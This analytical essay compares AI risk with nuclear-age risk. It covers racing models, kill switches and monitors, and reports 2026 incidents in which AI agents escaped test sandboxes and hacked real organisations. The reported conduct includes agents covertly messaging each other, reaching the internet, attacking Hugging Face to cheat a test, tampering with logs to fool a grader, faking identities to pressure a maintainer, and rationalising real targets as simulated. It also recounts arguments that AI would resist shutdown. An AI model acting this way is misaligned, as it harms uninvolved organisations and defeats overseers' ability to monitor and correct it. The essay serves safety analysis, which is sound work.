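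Fear of a disaster might fail to slow a race even when both rivals fully share it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) compares two rivals developing very capable AI with two in a nuclear standoff. In the AI race, whoever deploys first pays a cost I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first to deploy wins most of a prize V and the loser gets a share S. If it is not, each side suffers a loss D from the disaster.

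A rival deciding whether to go first compares leading with following. The loss from a disaster is the same in both cases, since nobody escapes it by coming second, so D cancels out. Going first pays whenever:

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

In the nuclear standoff, holding back preserves the peace. Only the attacker's side of the comparison includes D, and π now stands for the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used in reply. Striking first pays only if:

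V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 1, S = 0 and π = 0.5, and a disaster that means a loss of 100, the prize has to exceed 102 to justify a nuclear strike but only 2 to justify deploying the AI. If the loss is 1,000, the nuclear threshold rises to 1,002 and the AI threshold is still 2. On these assumptions, a worse shared disaster makes nuclear powers less willing to strike but has no effect on whether AI developers deploy.

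The result depends heavily on the assumption that if one side holds back, the other deploys anyway with the same chance of disaster. If holding back gave both sides longer for safety research, or made the rival more willing to wait, D would no longer cancel. Tan also cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that rivals choosing whether to start a race can settle into stable restraint if the danger outweighs the winner's advantage. Fear could therefore still help with AI, but mainly by leading rivals to agree, whereas in 1962 it was enough for each leader to be afraid separately.

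### A few governments

Kennedy and Khrushchev could end the Cuban missile crisis between them, but the competition in AI involves companies as well as governments. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two simultaneous AI races, one between the United States and China and the other among about five companies, or perhaps as few as two or as many as a dozen. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two.

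Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that Cold War deterrence developed among states that tightly controlled their arsenals, which others could measure. A private AI company might refuse to share a technology with its government in a crisis, or provoke a foreign power by conducting its own espionage.

The number of developers matters because a single careless one could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of releasing a system that nobody can control, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent with two developers and 46 per cent with twelve. Nuclear proliferation was less dangerous in this respect, because the world could survive one more nuclear state.

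Governments could keep the number of nuclear states low partly because making bomb fuel takes large, conspicuous plants. The advanced chips that developers need to train leading AI models are a partial equivalent. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's supply of this computing power. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear inspection if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in time.

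Chips are harder to detect than uranium, however, because they give off no radiation. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run copies. Many models only a generation behind the best are free to download. Anthropic kept one model, Mythos, from general release because of the model's hacking ability. According to Ferguson, the company expected others to match it within six to eighteen months. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb, even with spies inside the project.

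AI has this safeguard only in part and may lose it. The few firms and two governments leading AI development could still reach an agreement covering most of the danger, but once systems become cheap to copy, they will have less control over them.

### A weapon that does nothing until someone uses it

A missile stays in its silo until somebody fires it, and even the doomsday device that people feared in the Cold War was a crude object with no will of its own. Apart from accidents like Goldsboro, preventing nuclear catastrophe therefore meant controlling people, and most safeguards did this with codes, keys and chains of command. Rehman notes that AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

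Jason Matheny, a former American deputy national security adviser, has said that the United States and its competitors need to find the equivalent for AI of the permissive action link, the coded lock on nuclear weapons. Such a lock would be harder to make secure for AI, because an AI system, unlike a bomb, could try to bypass it.

States in earlier arms races risked being overtaken by a rival or starting a war, but Rendall and colleagues argue that AI adds the danger of losing control to the weapons themselves. They argue that people could not simply switch off a superintelligent system. A system with almost any aim would have a reason to prevent this, since it could not achieve the aim while switched off, and it might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. It would not need to be hostile to be dangerous, and they quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with the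 builder of a hydroelectric scheme who floods an anthill without bearing the ants any malice.

Barriers also give less protection against a system that adapts. Three independent barriers that are each down one hour in ten let through only about one in 1,000 random faults, such as the chip failure of 1980. But a system that can tell when all three are down, and can wait, will get through in about 1,000 hours on average, or six weeks.

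The best-known argument against this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI will become increasingly capable, but distinguish capability from power, because a capable system can do harm only with the access people give it. Operators can limit each system to the resources its task requires and install cut-offs that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They can also make its actions reversible, which was not possible with nuclear weapons.

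Such limits are worth having even if the pessimists are right, but how much they achieve depends on whether people keep them in place and whether they work as intended. People may loosen them because an agent with less access is usually less useful, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a constant temptation to let AI do larger tasks alone. Limits can also fail, as they did in 2026 when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment using flaws that the company had not noticed.

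### Time and independent sensors

The American officers who faced false alarms in 1979 and 1980 had only minutes to assess them, but they could check a faulty computer's warning against satellite and radar data. AI developers can study a model for weeks before releasing it, and they can take another month without the risk of losing a missile force that officers would face by waiting during a real attack. Developers would have less time if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

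Independent sensors are harder to get for AI than for missile warning. An incoming missile looks the same on radar whether or not anyone is watching, but Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI models can frequently detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. If a model behaves well in a hundred tests because it recognises them as tests, the results provide little more evidence than a single test would.

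Narayanan and Kapoor call deception by AI an engineering problem and point out that developers have an advantage in detecting it, because they can examine what happens inside a model and use other AI systems to help. These methods come closest to a second sensor that works on a different principle, though their value depends on how well researchers learn to interpret what they find. Records of what a system does outside the laboratory provide another check. The agents that escaped in 2026 went unnoticed on the internet for days, but the company they attacked detected them because, as ThePrint put it, they were "downright loud".

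Governments also need to see what their rivals are doing. In 1949, British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. Rehman recounts that some senior American officials still refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw more evidence. He expects no comparable sign when someone first deploys a superintelligence.

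This is a serious problem for "mutual assured AI malfunction", a plan to adapt deterrence to AI that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. States would threaten sabotage rather than retaliation after an attack. They would use cyberattacks, or force if necessary, to sabotage any rival's project that looked likely to achieve dominance, and the expectation of this would discourage such projects.

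AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states could not reliably judge when to act against a rival. They can track chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress would also be hard to track if it came in sudden bursts or were spread across many laboratories, and spying to measure a rival's progress looks the same as spying to steal its technology. A government might attack because it thought chips meant for an ordinary cloud service were being used to build superintelligence, or it might miss a real attempt to build it.

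The threat may also lack credibility. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China and the United States going to war over research that appeared harmless, though they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself. Even if the scheme deterred governments, it would not deter a misaligned system that had already escaped.

### A person who can refuse

In the nuclear age, a person could refuse to take the next step toward nuclear war, and fear for their own life was a good reason to refuse. The submarine captain Shumkov, for example, knew that firing his nuclear torpedo would destroy his boat.

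*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had AI models play leaders in simulated nuclear crises. A model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. Claude and Gemini in particular treated nuclear weapons as legitimate options and usually discussed them in purely practical terms. The models were reluctant to choose total annihilation, but not to start using nuclear weapons. They may lack the fear that holds people back, or they may have learned from Cold War writing that treats tactical weapons as usable.

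The result suggests that the taboo Schelling described may not carry over automatically to a model trained on text about it. It does not show that the same models would fire real weapons, since nobody dies in a simulation. The United States and China have both committed to keeping people in control of nuclear decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would do so, especially a weaker one that was losing ground.

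A veto is hard to place outside nuclear command. Governments can put a person at the last step of a nuclear launch, but a company's AI agents may take thousands of small actions a day, none of which looks like the last one before a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are optimists about control, think that requiring a person to approve every action would either lead that person to approve actions without checking them or put the company at a disadvantage against less careful competitors. They prefer audits and continuous monitoring, with people stepping in when something looks wrong. This is closer to the work of the officers who dismissed thousands of routine warnings than to what Arkhipov did on B-59, and it requires the people watching to recognise trouble early.

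### Profit and everyday use

Governments paid for nuclear weapons that they hoped never to fire, and they faced no commercial or competitive pressure to fire them, so the weapons could sit unused for decades. AI earns money only when people use it, so a company that holds a system back loses income and may lose its lead.

Narayanan and Kapoor see this difference as a reason for hope. For accidents with commercial AI, they think the right comparison is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. States raced to build weapons, but there was no equivalent race to build reactors. The harm from an unsafe reactor falls largely on the country that built it, and public hostility severely held back the industry. They also argue that careless companies tend to lose out. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo leads on safety and has done well, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind,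 and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media companies suffered little for neglecting safety, because the harm is much harder to trace to their products.

Everyday use also exposes flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, which breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. In this respect, Lindblom's method of muddling through suits AI better than it suited nuclear weapons, because it needs many small trials with quick feedback, which AI offers and nuclear war could never provide.

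The same reasoning gives much less protection against a takeover. A system that behaves well until it has enough power would pass the early trials. The harm would fall on everyone, not mainly on the careless firm or its country, so the market could not punish the firm afterwards. Organisations also may not wait for a system to prove itself. Ferguson quotes Shyam Sankar, of the defence software company Palantir, who wants the American military to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI, where a mistake could be most dangerous, out of their analysis.

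Unlike a bomb, AI can also help its designers make it safer. Defenders already use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could contribute to alignment research but do not expect this to matter much, because nobody has a good way to evaluate a proposed solution, and a system able to solve the problem would already have to be very capable and trustworthy. Their objection is weaker for work that people can check, such as finding a security hole, than for judging whether a more capable system is honest. They also concede that, although nobody can choose the physics of a reactor, designers could in principle choose how an AI thinks. But they believe today's developers understand their systems far too poorly to do so.

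Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on the claim that AI is an ordinary technology, whose effects will spread gradually while people remain in control. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, supports part of this with a survey of upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet. None was a complete break, and people eventually learned to govern each one, including nuclear weapons. But Makrehchi also thinks that AI carries some risk of an unprecedented break, and that treaties may be too slow because AI spreads much more easily than nuclear technology.

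*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too readily from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection has some force, since slow adoption by hospitals and banks is weak evidence of what the most capable systems can do in a laboratory.

Narayanan and Kapoor made testable predictions, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. By June 2026 Ferguson judged that one company's forecasting system was about as good as the best human forecasters. That does not refute the prediction, but very little further improvement would be needed to refute it.

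### Repeated draws and one unknown fact

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish risks that can be measured from those that mostly can't, which matters to anyone who hopes luck will be enough. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already on a course that would either hit or miss, and further measurements settled the question. An analyst who gives nuclear war a 10 per cent chance in the next decade has little to measure, because the outcome depends on crises that have not happened yet.

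The luck of the nuclear age was mostly spread over many separate events. Each crisis or false alarm was a new chance for things to go wrong, and between them people could improve the odds by installing a hotline or repairing a sensor. A long run of good outcomes is some evidence that the odds were favourable each time.

The difficulty of aligning a superintelligence is more like the course of the asteroid. Even a careless world might survive if alignment is easy, but if it is very hard, developers who rely on similar methods will probably all fail, however lucky humanity has been before. Karnofsky's hope that luck could be enough depended largely on facts about training that nobody could yet settle, and the nuclear near misses provide no evidence about those facts.

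Someone who thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, or hard, with a 70 per cent chance, would estimate the overall risk at 36 per cent. If they then learn of ten more nuclear crises that ended peacefully, they should still think the two cases equally likely, because the crises would have ended the same way in both. But if an experiment on AI gives a result that is four times as likely when alignment is easy, the probability of the easy case rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the estimated risk falls to about 16 per cent.

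Nuclear history can still affect the two figures for catastrophe, because they depend partly on how careful people are. Better institutions might reduce the 70 per cent figure to 50. But evidence about institutions cannot show which of the two cases is real. Surviving nuclear crises also left some facts unknown, such as how severe a nuclear winter would be.

A risk that depends on one unknown fact can be less dangerous than a risk that recurs. A 10 per cent risk every decade adds up to 41 per cent over fifty years, while a 10 per cent chance that alignment is impossibly hard stays at 10 per cent however many systems developers build. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because the true figure might be zero. The word is fair, but it does not mean that the risk is small or unimportant. The asteroid was also a speculative risk, and astronomers were right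 to keep measuring it.

They could do so from a safe distance. The decisive measurement of a superintelligence might require building one, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares insist that there is only one attempt. Research on weaker systems is safer, but it may not show how stronger ones will behave.

Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success with early AI systems will make people complacent, much as the absence of nuclear war has led governments to act as if deterrence will work forever. A system's good behaviour is evidence that alignment is easy only if the system would have been less likely to behave well if alignment were hard. A system too weak to gain anything by misbehaving would probably behave well in either case.

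## Whether AI incidents can serve as warnings

Muddling through depends on mistakes that people notice, survive and can still correct. Several such mistakes happened in 2026, when AI models from four companies broke into the computers of real organisations during security tests. The known damage was small, and the models left long records that people could study.

An AI incident can be a warning shot, meaning a limited failure that is visible and serious enough to change what people do. Many near misses warn nobody. The incident on the submarine B-59, for example, may have come close to catastrophe, but it warned almost nobody for forty years. A warning shot also need not be a near miss. India's 1974 nuclear test was nowhere near a catastrophe, yet it led exporters to tighten their rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called the 2026 incidents warning shots, but whether that is true depends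 on what people do in response.

### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case. In July the company was testing how well its models, mainly an unreleased research model, could exploit flaws in software. Many copies of the model, known as agents, worked on separate tasks without permission to communicate or use the internet. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test.

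*'Warning shots' for AI* reports that about 1,200 agents joined the exchange of messages and about 700 took part in the attack. The page is published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that considers loss of control over AI the world's most pressing problem. Some agents refused to join in, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical". Another doubted that it should attack a real company, but dropped its objection when a fellow agent told it to go ahead.

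OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic later found a fourth. In each case, the model had no internet access according to the prompt, but a mistake in a partner company's test environment had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and continued the attack.

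Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access during tests in its own laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions by the agents against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

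Anthropic first judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompts had misled the models. In September, it revised that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and identified two faults in the models' conduct. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its targets were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

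Some of the evidence came from replaying the records with changes. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, it more often acknowledged that it might cause real harm, but it generally carried on and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the earlier steps, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

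Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model had pursued a goal beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. The other incidents were worse in these respects. In the British test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone challenged it in public. OpenAI's agents cooperated on a large scale and tried to tamper with the logs of their actions, mainly to fool an automated grader.

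### What stood between the break-ins and a catastrophe

The table shows what limited the harm in five of the cases.

| Incident | What limited the harm | Kind of barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's malicious package | The repository's security system removed it in under an hour | Design, by an outside organisation |
| Mythos 5 in the British test | The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's staff followed up a security alert | Human action, helped by design |
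| Anthropic's research model | The model concluded that its target was real and stopped | Mostly luck |
| Opus 4.7's attack on a company | Nobody intervened | None |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Most agents stopped for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest | Luck and human action |

When Anthropic's researchers reran the research model from the moment it had backed off, it backed off again only about 5.5 per cent of the time. Its restraint looks like a success for training, but nobody could have counted on it. AISI acknowledged that its own escape was due to "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

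How close these events came to catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe. An attack that crippled a hospital might have needed little more than a different target. The agents went where they expected to find help with their tests, and by chance they did not look in a hospital.

An AI takeover was much further away. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and they spent days working out how to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain. They also ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could stop the runs and quarantine the model once it noticed. The agents' confusion is the least dependable of these barriers, because it will probably lessen as models improve. OpenAI's control of its computers was a deliberate barrier, but already weaker than it should have been, because some agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

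Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside researchers who investigated the attack, thought it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", the newsletter Platformer reports. Her figure is an impression of distance, not a probability. It is hard to judge how far the agents had come when nobody knows which of the remaining steps is the hardest.

The testers had turned off many of the safeguards that protect the public to measure everything the models could do. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that released products will behave this way. They are more worrying as evidence about development, where companies run their newest models with fewer safeguards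 and know least about what those models will do. In 2026, models attacked live targets while reasoning that the targets were simulated. NORAD made the opposite mistake in 1979, when simulated missiles got into its live warning system.

Some of the checks on these models were also not fully independent of them. Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors on the record of Mythos 5's attack. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because it read Mythos 5's reasoning and accepted that the targets were simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Cotra and her fellow investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the OpenAI agents' messages. Agents running that model had played a smaller part in the attack, and the investigators wrote that they could not rule out that it had lied to them. An AI monitor that accepts the reasoning of the model it is watching adds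 little protection, just as a second command post adds little if it reads the same faulty computer as the first.

### How quickly the news came out

The public heard about these incidents far sooner than about most nuclear close calls. The review of the Goldsboro bomb, for example, took forty-four years to become public. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days after locking out the remaining agents, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. AISI published its account a week after detecting its incident, and Anthropic published six days after finding its first three incidents.

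The incidents took longer to notice. Anthropic did not find its fourth case, which dated from January, until August because its first search had missed a set of records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the attacks on them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. But the people who handled a related failure in early July did not understand what those signs meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI was not running its monitors of models' reasoning on these tests. The company estimates that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

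Some of the disclosure depended on outsiders. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. In September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June and had used the wiki to share answers. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

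Agents that enter other people's systems leave traces there, so the incident is harder to hide than a quarrel aboard a submarine. Outsiders can find much less evidence of a failure inside a developer's own network. Cotra's team had six days of supervised access to OpenAI, and the agents' intrusion into the company's own systems was outside the scope of the team's report.

### What companies and governments did

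The companies acted within days. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company added monitors that can block actions before they happen, and asked outside testers to check that their environments are sealed and their tasks solvable.

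OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Its staff are now supposed to stop the activity behind a severe alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping an AI experiment by mistake wastes only time and money, whereas an officer who received a missile warning had no equally safe option.

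In September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The July attack probably contributed to the decision, because OpenAI had promised stricter alignment requirements in response to it. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

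Governments have mostly asked questions and set deadlines. In the United States, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These dates come from a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

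Members of Congress responded with letters, a Senate investigation and a series of bills. *AI #179 Part 2* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a 15-page bill from a Democrat and a Republican meant to deal with models that escape their developers' control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by early December there were three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and each would let the government block dangerous models. None of the three is law, and most of one proposal's measures would take 18 months to start.

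The European Union already had a law that might cover these incidents. Its AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). But lawyers dispute whether the law applies (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). One argument is that it exempts research, which may include tests on unreleased models.

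Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline eight months after the Cuban crisis, and a hotline is much simpler than a system for regulating AI. So it is too early, five months after the attack on Hugging Face, to call the official response a failure. But companies voluntarily chose most of the fixes that have taken effect so far.

### The case that warnings will bring a strong response

Fear of nuclear war made leaders treat the bomb differently from ordinary weapons. A run of worsening AI incidents might have a similar effect, because few people would want to release a more powerful system after watching weaker ones escape control. Developers would also be affected directly. A company whose agents had just broken into its own research cluster would have a self-interested reason to want better control of them.

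The events of 2026 give this argument some support. Two leading developers interrupted valuable work, and one withheld a model it had planned to sell. The letter in which AI company employees asked the American government to help pace development came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must slow the growth of their models' abilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. In a YouGov poll that month, half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. One poll cannot show how much of that concern the incidents caused.

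The incidents also changed the minds of people who already knew the arguments. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by an employee of an AI safety organisation who had scoffed at the idea that an AI might escape during a laboratory test. After the Hugging Face attack, the writer came to see a serious loss of control as the default path and thought the warning might jolt politicians into acting. But the writer also feared that people could take it seriously, build coalitions and discuss new laws, and still act far too slowly.

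There are also signs of technical progress. Anthropic simulated the conditions behind the incidents and counted the runs in which a model took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Anthropic thinks better training environments may explain the improvement. Since both newer models were available for testing so soon after the incidents, much of the improvement probably came from work already under way when the incidents happened.

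### How people can get used to warnings

Earlier warnings had little effect. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several from the preceding nine months. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful hacking operations. Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, and interest faded. An attacker then used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April Anthropic disclosed that an earlier Mythos model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages, but the disclosure was deep in a 244-page document.

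The essay suggests that the July incidents alarmed people partly because the companies stressed the incidents' importance. That would give developers considerable influence over which failures become warnings. Two of the ignored cases involved people misusing AI, so they gave less reason to worry about systems acting against their developers' wishes. The April escape is better evidence that people can overlook a warning, because it closely resembled what alarmed them in July.

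People can also become used to a danger by handling it every day. AISI had accepted the risk of giving weaker models internet access, and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alerts about flawed training environments as false positives. Before July, the company had already published descriptions of milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning. Experiments suggest that a near miss that does no serious harm often reassures people, and none of the 2026 break-ins is known to have done serious harm.

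A warning can also lead people to fix a narrower problem than the one it revealed. In August more than 100 companies signed a non-binding call for collective action to defend against AI-driven cyberattacks. Stronger computer security would limit the damage from the next escape, but it would not reduce a model's tendency to deceive people who get in its way.

### Missing and misleading warnings

A misaligned system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would give no warning. The 2026 agents did not do this, but they had some of the necessary abilities. They tried to falsify logs, and in follow-up questioning Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal that its models would behave this badly.

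One reply is that clumsy systems should come before subtle ones, so warnings will arrive while people can still act on them. The incidents fit that view well. The warnings will help more the longer the clumsy stage lasts, but AI has progressed fast enough that this stage could be short.

If such systems did learn to hide their aims, a period without visible incidents would be hard to interpret. Suppose an aligned system has a 95 per cent chance of getting through a year without a visible incident, a clumsy misaligned one 20 per cent, and a careful misaligned one 90 per cent. A quiet year is then almost five times as likely with the aligned system as with the clumsy one, but only 1.06 times as likely as with the careful one. Fewer incidents in 2027 than in 2026 would therefore be good evidence that developers had dealt with clumsy systems, but hardly any evidence about careful ones.

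The lesson of even a clear warning may not hold for later systems. In July Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its most recent model was the one that had stopped by itself, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. Six weeks later its experiments showed that this model usually did not stop. When researchers gave the newer Opus 5 part of the same record, it backed off less often than the original model had, although it did better on the records of the other incidents.

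The encouraging results from newer models have a similar limit. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The results don't show whether they would hold back in the real world or persuade themselves, as Mythos 5 did, that it was a simulation. To find out safely, researchers need a test that a model cannot distinguish from reality, which becomes harder to build as models get better at spotting tests.
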